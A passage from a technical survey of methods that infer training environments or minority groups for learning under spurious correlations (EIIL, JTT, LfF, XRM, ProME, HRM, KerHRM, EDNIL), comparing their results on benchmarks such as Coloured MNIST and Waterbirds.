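| Coloured MNIST | 13.8 | 68.4 | 65.5 (IRM) |
| Waterbirds | 60.3 | 78.7 | 84.6 (GroupDRO) |
| CivilComments | 61.6 | 67.0 | 69.8 (GroupDRO) |
| Adult-Confounded | 31.1 | 78.8 | none |

On Coloured MNIST, EIIL's lead over IRM is about equal to the standard deviation across ten runs, so it's safer to call this a tie. The binned shortcut reached 69.0%, and EIIL with the hand-coded colour rule reached 68.0%, so the ordinary reference model was already biased enough. All of these results are below the 72.6% reached by a model trained on greyscale images, which can't use colour.

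The most convincing case is Waterbirds, where EIIL placed most landbirds on water and waterbirds on land in the same inferred environment, as intended. It closed about three quarters of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and GroupDRO with true group labels, and average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.9%.

The CivilComments experiment shows that class balancing helps on that dataset, but not whether EIIL can find comments that mention particular identities. Creager and colleagues chose the reference model's settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which selected a model that gave every comment the same answer. The inferred environments were therefore just the toxic and non-toxic comments, the label split described in the objection above. Accuracy still rose because the second stage used GroupDRO, which can benefit from balancing the two classes. The same environments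 would have been useless with IRM.

Adult-Confounded is an altered version of a dataset of 48,842 US census records from 1994, in which the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Creager and colleagues resampled it so that 94% of men and 6% of women earn more than that in the training data, with the percentages reversed in the test data. EIIL's test accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 61.3% for ARL (adversarially reweighted learning), which trains a second network to find examples that should get more weight. These figures are optimistic for every method, because the researchers tried each one 20 times on the test data and kept the best settings.

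A further experiment on this dataset separates the effect of the invariance penalty from the effect of reweighting examples. IRM adds up the average loss of each environment, so an example in a small environment counts for more than one in a large environment. With this reweighting alone, accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 79.8% for the full method and 17.6% for IRM with random environments. Most of the improvement over ERM therefore came from the reweighting, and the penalty added 10.6 points.

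The same should be true of the ideal split on Coloured MNIST. If the 85% of digits whose colour agrees with the label and the 15% whose colour disagrees get equal total weight, colour matches the label half the time and carries no information about it. Ordinary training on the reweighted data would then favour shape, so EIIL's success on this benchmark isn't strong evidence that the invariance penalty contributes much.

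### Other ways to obtain the split

Later methods also look for a revealing split but try to depend less on finding the right reference model. Le, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025), in *Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments*, used the internal representations of a fully trained ERM model instead of its errors. They grouped Coloured MNIST digits into eight clusters by running k-means on the output of the network's second-to-last layer. The clusters separated the digits almost perfectly by colour (99.99% purity) but less well by label (85%).

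Le and colleagues treat the digits with the rarer label in each cluster as minority examples, which form the first environment. The second environment contains the same examples plus an equal number with the common label. If the clusters are pure, colour matches the label 0% of the time in the first environment and 50% in the second. IRM trained on these two environments reached 68.0% accuracy, compared with 68.4% for EIIL and 66.9% for IRM with the original environments.

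Ordinary training on the second environment alone reached 65.7%, which again suggests that most of the improvement comes from balancing the data. But the penalty also seemed to help. When Le and colleagues varied how often colour disagreed with the label at test, from 10% to 90%, IRM with their environments beat ERM trained on a hand-balanced dataset every time. They also built two environments by hand, with colour agreeing with the label 10% of the time in one and 90% in the other. IRM then reached about 73%, level with a greyscale model. This supports Creager and colleagues' view that the original environments are too similar.

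Le and colleagues' method needs a reference model whose representations cluster by the spurious feature more than by the label, so their claim that it places no restrictions on the reference model is true only of how the model is trained. They tested this only on Coloured MNIST. The method would probably discard colour even on MCOLOR, where colour is the true cause.

You can also bias the reference model on purpose. One tool for this is *generalized cross-entropy*, a loss that LfF uses for its biased model:

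$$\ell_q = \frac{1 - p^q}{q},$$

where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, this multiplies each example's gradient by p^q, so training concentrates on examples the model already gets right. Networks often learn easy features first, and the loss reinforces them. A reference model trained this way could keep EIIL's split on colour even when few labels are flipped and shape is the better predictor. It replaces the assumption that the spurious feature is more *predictive* with the assumption that it is easier to *learn*, which fails on MCOLOR. The setting q also matters a great deal. When Creager and colleagues ran LfF on Coloured MNIST with the default q of 0.7, it scored 90.0% at test but 15.0% in training, because it had learned to predict the opposite of what colour suggests.

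Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, use EIIL's environments to choose between models. Their method, EVaLS, retrains only the last layer of a trained ERM model, on equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss examples. EIIL splits a separate part of the validation data into two environments, and each is divided again by label. EVaLS then selects the version of the model with the highest accuracy on its worst resulting group. It therefore needs no group labels at any stage, and its worst-group accuracy was 88.4% on Waterbirds and 85.3% on CelebA. GroupDRO trained on EIIL's environments reached 77.2% and 81.7%, even though it used true group labels to choose its settings.

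Ghaznavi and colleagues also measured how well EIIL separates the groups. For each class, they compared the share of minority examples in the two inferred environments. A perfect split would give a difference of 100 percentage points. The average was 28.7 points on datasets with spurious correlations, so even a rough split can be good enough for choosing a model. The difference was only 0.8 points for the smaller class of CivilComments, and 1.1 and 1.9 points for two of the three classes of MultiNLI. On MultiNLI, GroupDRO with EIIL's environments had a worst-group accuracy of 61.2%, below ERM's 64.8%. Ghaznavi and colleagues attribute this to the kind of shift in these two datasets, where the rare attributes don't predict the label well and so have little effect on the outputs that EIIL uses.

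EIIL did much better on UrbanCars, an image dataset with more than one spurious feature. GroupDRO reached 76.5% accuracy on the worst group with EIIL's inferred environments and 73.1% with the available group labels, while ERM reached 18.7%. The available labels don't cover every spurious feature in the images, but a reference model's errors can reflect unlabelled ones.

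## Can a biased model's mistakes stand in for environment labels?

Ideally, EIIL's search separates a reference model's mistakes from its correct answers. Several other methods skip the search and use the mistakes directly, either giving those examples extra weight or putting them in their own environment. They all assume that a network learns the spurious feature first because it is the easiest, so the examples the model still gets wrong early in training should be mostly minority examples.

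### Easy features come first

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, tested this assumption on a ten-digit version of Coloured MNIST, in which 99% of the training images of each digit share one colour. They trained a network to name the digit and tested it on images whose colours were unrelated to the digits. It was 50.3% accurate, compared with 96.4% for a network trained without the correlation. When they trained a network to name the colour instead, making the digit the misleading feature, accuracy was 99.97%, compared with 100% without the correlation. The correlation was equally strong in both tasks, so the difference arose because colour is easier to learn than shape.

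The training curves fit this explanation. When colour was the misleading feature, the loss on majority examples (those whose colour fits the digit) quickly dropped to zero. The loss on minority examples rose at first and began to fall only when the majority loss was almost zero. In the swapped task, the two curves were nearly indistinguishable. So when the spurious feature is easier to learn, a model's mistakes reveal the minority examples for part of training.

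### Three ways to use the mistakes

Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two networks side by side. The first uses generalized cross-entropy to strengthen its early preference for the easy feature. The second network uses ordinary cross-entropy, but each example gets the weight

$$W(x) = \frac{\ell_B(x)}{\ell_B(x) + \ell_D(x)},$$

where ℓ_B is the loss of the biased network on that example and ℓ_D is the loss of the second one. Suppose the biased network gives the correct label of a majority example a probability of 99%, and the second network gives it 70%. The weight is then about 0.03. For a minority example where these probabilities are 5% and 50%, the weight is 0.81.

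LfF needs the first network to be deliberately biased. With that bias, it reached 74.0% accuracy on the ten-digit task. When Nam and colleagues trained the first network with ordinary cross-entropy, the final accuracy was 49.9%, no better than ERM. An ordinary network partly learns the digit shapes and classifies about half of the minority examples correctly, so its losses no longer distinguish them from the majority.

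Just Train Twice (JTT) is simpler. It trains a first model with ERM for a limited number of epochs, collects the misclassified training examples in an *error set* E, and trains a second model from scratch with extra weight on that set:

$$\min_f \; \lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{i \in E} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Liu and colleagues, who developed JTT, found that its error set on Waterbirds included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the group on which ERM does worst, but these made up only 19.1% of the set. Their figures imply that the set held roughly 260 images. About 27% were landbirds on water, the other minority group, and just over half were waterbirds on water, where the background matches the label. These last images are in the set because waterbirds are rare overall in the training data, and the first model tends to predict "landbird".

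About half of the error set therefore isn't what the assumption predicts, but those images still help. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they replaced every image in the set with a random one from the same group, accuracy barely changed (86.0%). JTT therefore seems to work by changing the balance of classes and backgrounds, and it doesn't matter much which images the first model gets wrong.

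*Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) uses the first model's predictions as a guess at the spurious feature. It trains the second model partly with a contrastive loss, which pulls together the internal representations of examples with the same label but different first-model predictions, such as a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land. The loss also pushes apart the representations of examples with different labels but the same prediction, such as a waterbird and a landbird that are both on water. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.5% with these pairs, but only 62.3% with pairs chosen by label alone.

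They also measured how much wrong guesses lower each method's accuracy. On a version of Coloured MNIST with 99.5% majority examples, they started from the true colours and replaced a share of them at random. With 1% replaced, JTT's worst-group accuracy dropped from 78.4% to 70.2%, and with 25% replaced it dropped to 43.6%. Correct-n-Contrast's dropped from 80.6% to 76.5% and 53.2%, respectively. Even 1% noise hurts JTT, probably because only 0.5% of the examples are minority examples and the false errors outnumber them.

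### Stopping the first model at the right time

These methods all need a first model that is biased enough, and they control the bias in different ways. JTT and EIIL limit the number of epochs, Correct-n-Contrast penalizes large weights, and LfF changes the loss. A model trained too little makes mistakes of every kind, while one trained too long makes hardly any.

Pezeshki and colleagues found that on Waterbirds, the final worst-group accuracy was 79% when the first model stopped training at exactly the right time. Without early stopping it was 68%, not far above ERM's 61%. Liu and colleagues similarly found that JTT did well when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and worse when it trained for fewer or more.

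Finding the right stopping point normally requires validation data with group labels. Liu and colleagues compared tuning the methods by worst-group accuracy with tuning them by average accuracy, which needs no group labels.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Tuned for worst group | Tuned for average |
|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds | 86.7 | 62.5 |
| LfF, Waterbirds | 78.0 | 44.1 |
| JTT, CelebA | 81.1 | 40.6 |
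| LfF, CelebA | 77.2 | 24.4 |

Without group labels for tuning, both methods did worse than an ERM model tuned for its worst group, which scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. But the labelled set can be small, since JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with only 119 labelled validation images.

### XRM: making the first model more biased

Cross-risk minimization (XRM), the method of Pezeshki and colleagues, tries to remove the need for both early stopping and group labels. It randomly splits the training examples between two networks with the same design, the "twins", and trains each only on its own half. Each example is therefore new to one twin, which can't have memorized it and has to predict its label from general patterns learned on other examples.

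During training, XRM replaces some labels with these held-out predictions. If the held-out twin predicts a class with confidence p, and there are n classes, the example takes on that class as its new label with probability

$$\frac{n}{n-1}\Big(p - \frac{1}{n}\Big).$$

With two classes this is 2p − 1. A confidence of 0.9 gives a probability of 0.8, and a confidence of 0.5 (a pure guess) gives zero. The formula keeps the networks from changing many labels at the start, when their predictions are still random. If the prediction agrees with the current label, nothing changes.

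If a picture of a waterbird in a forest belongs to twin A's half, twin B has not trained on it and might predict "landbird" with 90% confidence because of the trees. XRM will then probably change the label to "landbird", and A will train on the picture as a landbird in a forest. This makes A rely more on the background, so A makes more confident mistakes on B's half, and those change the labels that B trains on. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an echo chamber. The relabelling keeps the twins from learning exceptions like this waterbird, which a network would eventually learn in ordinary training.

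XRM also has its own rule for choosing settings such as the learning rate. Pezeshki and colleagues run it with ten combinations of settings and keep the run that ends with the most changed labels, reasoning that each change marks a confident held-out mistake. They discard the rare runs in which the twins misclassify an entire class. On Waterbirds, the settings chosen this way led to 87.3% worst-group accuracy, and many other settings did almost as well.

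The last step is the *cross-mistake rule*. An example goes into the "mistake" environment if either twin misclassifies it, and into the other environment if both get it right. The rule must compare the predictions with the original labels. The short program printed in the paper uses the changed labels instead, which would hide the examples XRM is meant to find. The rule also works on validation data, so GroupDRO can be trained and tuned without human group labels.

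On Waterbirds, GroupDRO reached 88.1% with XRM's groups and 86.5% with the true ones. The gap was much larger on the two-class Coloured MNIST, where GroupDRO scored 69.7% with XRM's groups and 10.1% with the original environments. A model that uses only colour does well in both original training environments, whereas XRM separates out the digits for which colour predicts the wrong label.

Another experiment shows more directly that the twins are biased in the intended way. Pezeshki and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a picture of a coat or a dress. The clothing always determined the label, while the digit agreed with it 99% of the time in training but only half the time at test. When they erased the digits, an XRM twin's outputs became almost constant, so it had been relying on the digit alone. An ERM model still responded partly to the clothing. GroupDRO reached 86.7% worst-group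 accuracy with XRM's groups and 85.3% with the true groups, compared with 50.7% for ERM.

### Four versions of Coloured MNIST

XRM removes the stopping problem but still assumes that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the invariant one. Pezeshki and colleagues tested cases where this is false. They built four versions of Coloured MNIST, in which the invariant feature is either shape (hard to learn) or colour (easy), and is either the weaker or the stronger predictor in training. In the test data, the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

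| Invariant feature | Shape agrees with label (pooled) | Colour agrees with label (pooled) | ERM | XRM + GroupDRO | Invariant feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, weaker | 75% | 85% | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Shape, stronger | 85% | 75% | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Colour, weaker | 85% | 75% | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Colour, stronger | 75% | 85% | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.85 |

XRM does better than ERM whenever shape is invariant, and worse whenever colour is. The second row improves on EIIL, which fails with an ordinary reference model when shape is the better predictor. XRM succeeds there because its twins use colour even though it is less reliable.

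You can't use the training data to decide which method to apply, because the first and last rows have the same pooled statistics, as do the two middle rows. This is another instance of the impossibility theorem. With data like that in the first and last rows, switching from ERM to XRM gains 34 points if shape is invariant and loses 28 if colour is. In the middle rows, it gains 15 points or loses 35. You can measure which feature is stronger and even which one a network learns faster, but you can't tell from either which relation will hold at test. Pezeshki and colleagues recommend XRM for problems where you want the model to ignore the feature it learns fastest. That is reasonable advice, but to follow it you have to know that you have such a problem.

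The exact scores are a little odd, because the versions have identical pooled data and so should produce the same model. A model that follows shape closely enough to score 0.71 in the first version should score about 0.15 in the last, but XRM scored 0.57. ERM's scores don't match a single model either. Something other than the pooled statistics must have differed between the versions, perhaps the training settings or how the images were made, so the pattern of wins and losses is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps.

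### ProME: splitting by margin

ProME, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, replaces the division into right and wrong answers with a ranking. It first trains a network in the ordinary way for a few epochs. It then averages the network's feature vectors over each class and scales each average to length 1, which gives one *prototype* per class. For an example x with label y, the *margin* is

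$$s(x,y) = \cos(\phi(x), \mu_y) - \cos(\phi(x), \mu_{y'}),$$

where φ(x) is the example's feature vector, μ_y is the prototype of its own class and μ_{y′} that of the other class. A waterbird on land should have a low margin, because its background makes it resemble the landbirds. ProME splits the training data at the median margin into two environments of equal size. The same network then continues training with the IRM penalty and a second penalty on the difference in average loss between the environments.

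ProME still gets two environments if the network classifies every training example correctly, because the split depends only on the order of the margins. But that order has to reflect the spurious feature, and Wang and colleagues state this as a formal condition. Let Q be +1 if the spurious feature points to the right label and −1 if it points to the wrong one. They assume that the feature vector, multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the label, has the form u + Qv + noise, where u is the part all examples share and v is the part due to the spurious feature. If the network's prototypes differ along v, and the noise is small compared with that difference, every minority example has a lower margin than every majority example. This condition formalizes the easy-feature-first assumption but does not establish whether v is really spurious.

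Wang and colleagues report that minority examples make up 68% of the low-margin half on Waterbirds and 1% of the high-margin half. These shares appear to come from the test images, where minority examples are far more common. They can't describe the training environments, because only 5% of the training images are minority examples, and even a perfect median split would make them 10% of the low-margin half. A separate measurement on the training images implies that about 96% of the minority examples fell in the low-margin half, so ranking by margin works well. But the background agrees with the label for about 90% of images in that half and nearly 100% in the other, which isn't a large contrast for an invariance penalty to use.

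After this training, ProME uses group labels in a "repair" step. It freezes several saved versions of the network, trains a new last layer for each on group-balanced validation data, and keeps the version with the best worst-group accuracy. Controlled comparisons show that this step accounts for most of the result on Waterbirds.

| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy (%) | Before repair | After repair |
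|---|---|---|
| ProME | 78.9 | 90.3 |
| Split by loss instead of margin | 81.2 | 91.6 |
| No invariance penalties | 73.0 | 90.7 |
| Margins from a separate, frozen model | 69.0 | 90.6 |

The evidence for the prototype margin itself is weak. Before repair, the penalties add about 6 points, and using the network's own margins adds about 10. After repair, all four variants are within 1.3 points of each other, and the ordinary loss does at least as well as the margin. In the main experiments, ProME reached 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. Its average of 87.0% is 3.1 points above the next best method with the same access to group labels. But retraining the last layer of an ERM model on group-labelled data gives 92.9% on Waterbirds. Most of ProME's lead comes from CivilComments, where the variants also ended up almost equal after repair in a shortened run.

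### Mislabelled and unusual examples

A model can also get an example wrong because the label is wrong. Nam and colleagues noted that networks learn minority examples late in training, as earlier work had found for randomly labelled examples. Pezeshki and colleagues point to CrossSplit, a method for noisy labels that, like XRM, trains two networks on separate halves of the data. CrossSplit treats confident held-out mistakes as signs of wrong labels and corrects those labels, whereas XRM treats the same mistakes as signs of a spurious feature.

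Ahn and Yun (2022, *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*) tested what happens when a dataset contains both minority examples and wrong labels. In their ten-digit Coloured MNIST, 1% of the images are minority examples and 10% of the labels are random, so wrong labels outnumber minority examples by about nine to one. They randomised the labels after colouring the images, so a wrong label usually disagrees with both colour and shape. In the standard two-class version, the colour follows the noisy label, so wrong labels don't add to the mistakes of a colour-based model. They ran the same test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects, with image corruptions such as blur as the spurious feature. The table gives accuracy on test data without the spurious correlation.

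| Accuracy (%) with 10% random labels | Coloured MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 39.2 | 25.4 |
| LfF | 29.9 | 24.5 |
| JTT | 63.2 | 23.8 |
| EIIL | 24.5 | 20.3 |
| DENEB | 91.8 | 26.1 |

LfF and EIIL did worse than ERM on both datasets. JTT still helped on Coloured MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. Cleaning the labels first doesn't solve the problem, because the standard cleaning methods removed the minority examples along with nearly all the wrong labels.

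Ahn and Yun's own method, DENEB, finds minority examples by measuring how uncertain a biased model is about each image, without using the image's label. It trains the biased model only on examples with low loss, which are mostly correctly labelled majority examples. The model's prediction is still confident for a mislabelled majority image, because the colour and shape indicate the same digit, but uncertain for a minority image, because they conflict. DENEB then trains a final model, sampling the uncertain images more often and using a loss that resists label noise.

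This worked very well on Coloured MNIST, but the gain over ERM on CIFAR-10 was within the variation between runs. On two sets of real photographs with 10% random labels, DENEB gained 8 and 4 points over ERM. DENEB also needs a biased model that has learned some shape as well as colour, which XRM is designed to prevent. A model that used *only* colour would be just as confident about minority images as about the rest.

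Some examples are correctly labelled but hard to classify. On MultiNLI, the worst group makes up 1.0% of the training data and only 2.2% of JTT's error set, so nearly all of the first model's mistakes are in other groups. When Pezeshki and colleagues ran XRM on the original CIFAR-10, the twins correctly classified planes against blue skies and deer on green landscapes, but made mistakes on less typical pictures. The twins may have relied on the background, or the unusual pictures may just be harder.

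A split by difficulty can still be useful. Pezeshki and colleagues applied XRM to pooled art, cartoons and sketches from the PACS dataset, which also contains photographs. XRM separated most pictures of houses by style but put every dog in the same environment. They then tested on each of the four styles in turn, training on the other three with CORAL, which makes feature distributions similar across environments. Accuracy on the hardest style was 77.3% with XRM's environments and 77.7% with the true styles. With random environments it was 71.6%, slightly below ERM's 72.6%.

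## Can environments and an invariant model be learned in alternation?

Most of the methods so far infer environments once, from a first model, and keep them. If that model relies on the wrong features, that error affects every later step. Heterogeneous Risk Minimization (HRM), which Liu and colleagues introduced with their cat-and-dog photographs, instead learns an invariant model from the environments it finds, uses that model to find better environments, and repeats. HRM worked very well in simulations, but its theory doesn't guarantee that the process reaches the right answer.

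HRM addresses a circular problem. Useful environments should differ in how the unstable features relate to the label, so finding such environments requires knowing which features are unstable. But identifying those features requires environments to compare.

The cat-and-dog example shows why even recorded environments may not break the circle. It starts from four kinds of photographs:

| Kind | Cats | Dogs |
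|---|---|---|
| 1 | in water, signed Irma | on grass, signed Eric |
| 2 | on grass, signed Eric | in water, signed Irma |
| 3 | in water, signed Eric | on grass, signed Irma |
| 4 | on grass, signed Irma | in water, signed Eric |

Suppose the training data come in two labelled folders. Folder A is 90% kind 1 and 10% kind 2, while folder B is 90% kind 3 and 10% kind 4. Comparing the folders exposes the signature but not the background. If you divide each folder into its two kinds, water always means "cat" in kinds 1 and 3 and never does in kinds 2 and 4. But to make that division, you already have to suspect the background. (Strictly, the example only works if you test each feature separately. The animal determines the label here, so any set of features that includes the animal passes the invariance condition.)

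### One round of HRM

HRM works on tables and assumes that every input column is either invariant or unstable. A mask M holds a number between 0 and 1 for each column. The invariant part of an input X is M ⊙ X (each column multiplied by its mask value), and the unstable part is Ψ = (1 − M) ⊙ X. HRM starts by treating every column as unstable, then repeats three steps.

**Clustering.** HRM fits K prediction functions f₁, …, f_K, each of which predicts the label from the unstable part in its own way. Cluster j assumes that the label follows a bell curve around fⱼ(Ψ), with density hⱼ(Ψ, Y). The functions and the cluster shares qⱼ minimize

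$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sum_{j=1}^{K} q_j\, h_j(\psi_i, y_i), \qquad P(j \mid \psi_i, y_i) = \frac{q_j h_j(\psi_i,y_i)}{\sum_l q_l h_l(\psi_i,y_i)}.$$

HRM solves this with *expectation-maximization*. It computes the probability on the right for every example and cluster, refits each function with these probabilities as weights, and repeats. It then assigns each example to an environment at random according to its final probabilities. This groups examples by the rule that links features to the label, so similar inputs can end up in different environments. For example, a cat in water and a dog in water can be separated because they follow opposite rules, even though they have the same background.

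**Learning the mask.** Given these environments, HRM trains a predictor with parameters θ together with the mask, by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[L^e\big] + \lambda\,\operatorname{trace}\big(\operatorname{Var}_e(\nabla_\theta L^e)\big),$$

where Lᵉ is the average loss in environment e plus a small charge for every column kept. The second term is the invariance penalty. If a larger weight on some column would lower the loss in one environment and raise it in another, the gradients disagree, and HRM can reduce the penalty by dropping the column. IRM pushes the gradient towards zero in every environment, whereas this penalty only pushes the gradients to agree.

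**Taking the complement.** The columns that the mask drops become the new unstable part, and the clustering starts again.

Creager and colleagues found no benefit from alternating in EIIL. In *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021) suggest that this may be because a model discards unstable features as it becomes more invariant, so its representation gradually loses the information needed to tell environments apart. HRM avoids this by clustering on the discarded features.

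### What the theorems guarantee

The loop should improve with each round because invariant features interfere with clustering. If the clustering functions can use a good invariant feature, they all rely on it and become similar. Without it, they have to use the unstable features, whose relation to the label differs between environments.

On Coloured MNIST, removing the invariant feature, shape, slightly increases the difference between the two original environments. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their label probabilities, which is zero when the environments agree, is about 0.039 when the label is predicted from both colour and shape, and about 0.044 when it is predicted from colour alone.

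For the general case, Liu and colleagues assume that for any two environments i and j,

$$I^{c}_{i,j}(Y;\Phi^*\mid\Psi^*) \;\ge\; \max\big(I_i(Y;\Phi^*\mid\Psi^*),\; I_j(Y;\Phi^*\mid\Psi^*)\big),$$

where Φ\* and Ψ\* are the true invariant and unstable features. The terms on the right measure how much the invariant features improve a prediction within one environment, once you already have the unstable ones. The term on the left measures the same improvement for a predictor that is fitted in one environment and used in the other. The assumption is plausible, because a predictor that relies on unstable features does badly after a move, which leaves more for the invariant features to repair.

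From this assumption they prove that clusters lie at least as far apart without the invariant features as with them. In the proof, the difference between the two distances is exactly the cross-environment term minus Iᵢ. The assumption is therefore nearly the same as the conclusion, and you can't check it without knowing the environments.

Their main result, Theorem 4.3, has two halves:

- If the environments are good enough to rule out every unstable feature, the mask step finds the best invariant predictor.
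- If the invariant features are already right and the data include every environment, then *some* partition that minimizes the clustering loss also rules out every unstable feature.

So the loop can stay at the correct features and environments once it reaches them. The theorem doesn't show that the loop gets there from its starting point, where neither is correct. It also doesn't rule out other partitions with the same clustering loss. In the binary shape and colour data, for example, the clustering loss can't single out the true partition.

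Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no convergence guarantee for the clustering. The clustering and mask steps also minimize different quantities, so no single quantity has to decrease from round to round. Alternating between them could also reinforce an early mistake. If an early mask keeps a spurious column, the next clustering ignores that column and may not reveal that it is spurious.

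### How HRM did in tests

The first simulation creates a spurious feature through biased selection. One of ten input columns has nothing to do with the target Y at first. The simulation then keeps each candidate example with probability

$$|r|^{-5\,|f(\phi)-\operatorname{sign}(r)\,v|},$$

where f(φ) is the target without its noise and v is the value of the biased column. With r = 1.9, an example is certain to stay if v equals f(φ), but has only a 20% chance if they differ by 0.5. The column therefore resembles the target in the data that remain. A negative r reverses the relation. The training set has 2,000 examples, 95% with r = 1.9 and 5% with r = −1.1, and the ten test environments range from r = −3 to r = 3.

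In the second simulation, the spurious feature is an effect of the target, Y. It is almost a copy of Y in the first training environment and gets noisier until it is nearly useless in the last of seven test environments. The table gives average squared errors, so lower is better. Only IRM received the true environment labels.

| Error | ERM | EIIL | IRM | HRM, one round | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
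| Selection bias, average over test environments | 0.510 | 0.507 | 0.456 | 0.488 | 0.449 |
| Selection bias, worst test environment | 0.608 | 0.613 | 0.472 | 0.577 | 0.465 |
| Spurious effect, first training environment | 0.290 | 0.075 | 0.306 | 1.060 | 0.317 |
| Spurious effect, last test environment | 0.689 | 1.884 | 0.392 | 1.430 | 0.320 |

HRM did slightly better than IRM on selection bias and clearly better on the spurious effect. In the second simulation, the noise in Y has a variance of 0.3, so a model that uses only the causes can't get an error much below 0.3. HRM's error stayed between 0.314 and 0.322 in all ten environments. EIIL reached a training error of 0.075 only by using the effect, and its error rose at test. In the first simulation, HRM's lead over IRM grew with the number of columns. With 40 columns, four of them biased, the worst errors were 0.482 for HRM, 0.540 for IRM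 and 0.719 for ERM.

The one-round results are the best evidence that alternation helps. On selection bias, one round gave only about a fifth of HRM's improvement over ERM in the worst environment. In the second simulation, one round did far worse than ERM, even on the training environments, probably because the first mask had dropped columns needed for prediction, but later rounds corrected this. When the data had five causes and five effects instead of nine causes and one effect, the error in the last environment was 0.980 for ERM, 0.533 after one round, and 0.335 with the full loop.

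Both simulations fit HRM's assumption that each column is purely invariant or purely unstable. Liu and colleagues also tested HRM on three real tables, which covered car insurance purchases, incomes and house prices. HRM had the lowest error in 16 of 18 test environments, ahead of IRM, which was given environment labels. On house prices, though, IRM's two environments were houses built in 1900–1909 and in 1910–1919, and these may not differ enough for IRM to learn much. Lin and colleagues later found that HRM scored no better than chance on their data with a shift over time.

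### KerHRM: removing a direction instead of a column

A mask over columns doesn't work for images, because every pixel of a coloured digit carries some information about both shape and colour, so dropping a pixel loses both. KerHRM, the kernelized version of HRM, instead runs the same loop on features taken from a neural network.

It relies on an approximation. If a network's weights w stay close to their starting values w₀, then

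$$f_w(x) \approx f_{w_0}(x) + \nabla_w f_{w_0}(x)^{\top}(w - w_0).$$

The right-hand side is a linear model whose inputs, the *neural tangent features*, are the entries of the gradient ∇f at w₀, one for each weight in the network. These features don't change during training, so KerHRM can treat them much as HRM treats the columns of a table. A network can have millions of weights, so KerHRM first compresses the gradient to a vector ψ(x), which has 10 to 25 components in the experiments.

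KerHRM then clusters the examples and uses the gradient-variance penalty to learn an invariant *direction* θ in this compressed space. To get the unstable part, it subtracts whatever lies along that direction:

$$\psi_V(x) = \psi(x) - \frac{\langle \psi(x), \theta\rangle}{\|\theta\|^2}\,\theta.$$

The next clustering uses ψ_V. Meanwhile, the real network trains on the ordinary loss plus a penalty that pushes the change in its outputs to align with θ.

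In one test, Liu and colleagues rotated the inputs at random, so that every column mixed invariant and spurious features. The spurious feature matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% at test. KerHRM reached 69.3% test accuracy, against 48.8% for HRM, 40.1% for IRM with labels and 25.4% for ERM. KerHRM's accuracy stayed between 66.8% and 69.8% with two to five clusters, though the clustering took much longer to converge when the number of clusters was far from the true number.

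On a version of Coloured MNIST with 20% of the labels flipped, KerHRM reached 64.8% test accuracy, up from 29.6% after a single round. HRM scored 28.2% and ERM 10.6%. Over the rounds, the colour–label relation differed more between the inferred environments and test accuracy rose, as the feedback argument predicts. KerHRM also beat IRM, but IRM scored only 46.8% here, compared with about 66% in several other studies. IRM may have scored lower here because it was trained on only 5,000 images and its settings were chosen without using the test data.

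KerHRM takes a lot of computation and is unstable. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, ran it on 5,000 images, while other methods used all 50,000, and left it out of their tests with large pretrained networks. Its accuracy on Coloured MNIST averaged 58.0%, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points across random seeds. In some runs on census data, it hardly improved from round to round.

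### EDNIL: one network with several heads

Huang and colleagues' own method, EDNIL, replaces the clusters with a network that has one shared body and several output layers, or *heads*. Each head predicts the label according to the rule of one environment. An example's probability of belonging to environment e depends on how well that head predicts its label:

$$P(e \mid x, y) = \frac{\exp(-\ell_e(x,y)/\tau)}{\sum_{e'} \exp(-\ell_{e'}(x,y)/\tau)},$$

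where ℓₑ is the loss of head e, and a smaller τ makes the assignment sharper. If two heads have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and τ is 0.5, the example belongs to the first environment with probability 83%.

Three losses train this network. The first rewards confident assignments, which drives the heads towards different rules. The second penalizes any dependence between environment and label, since otherwise the network could put each class in its own environment. The third penalizes differences between environments in the current invariant model's average loss. This feedback from the invariant model discourages the heads from splitting the data by the invariant features. EDNIL alternates between updating this network and training a second network with IRM on the inferred environments.

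The table shows accuracy on the hardest test set or group. Huang and colleagues gave IRM ideal environments, which they built from the known spurious features.

| Accuracy (%) | ERM | EIIL | KerHRM | EDNIL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 21.7 | 63.1 | 58.0 | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| Adult-Confounded | 40.7 | 70.2 | 67.9 | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| Waterbirds | 72.8 | 68.6 | – | 78.6 | 83.2 |
| SNLI | 52.6 | 51.7 | – | 54.5 | 56.9 |

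(SNLI is a sentence-pair task like MultiNLI, in which the second sentence alone often gives away the answer.)

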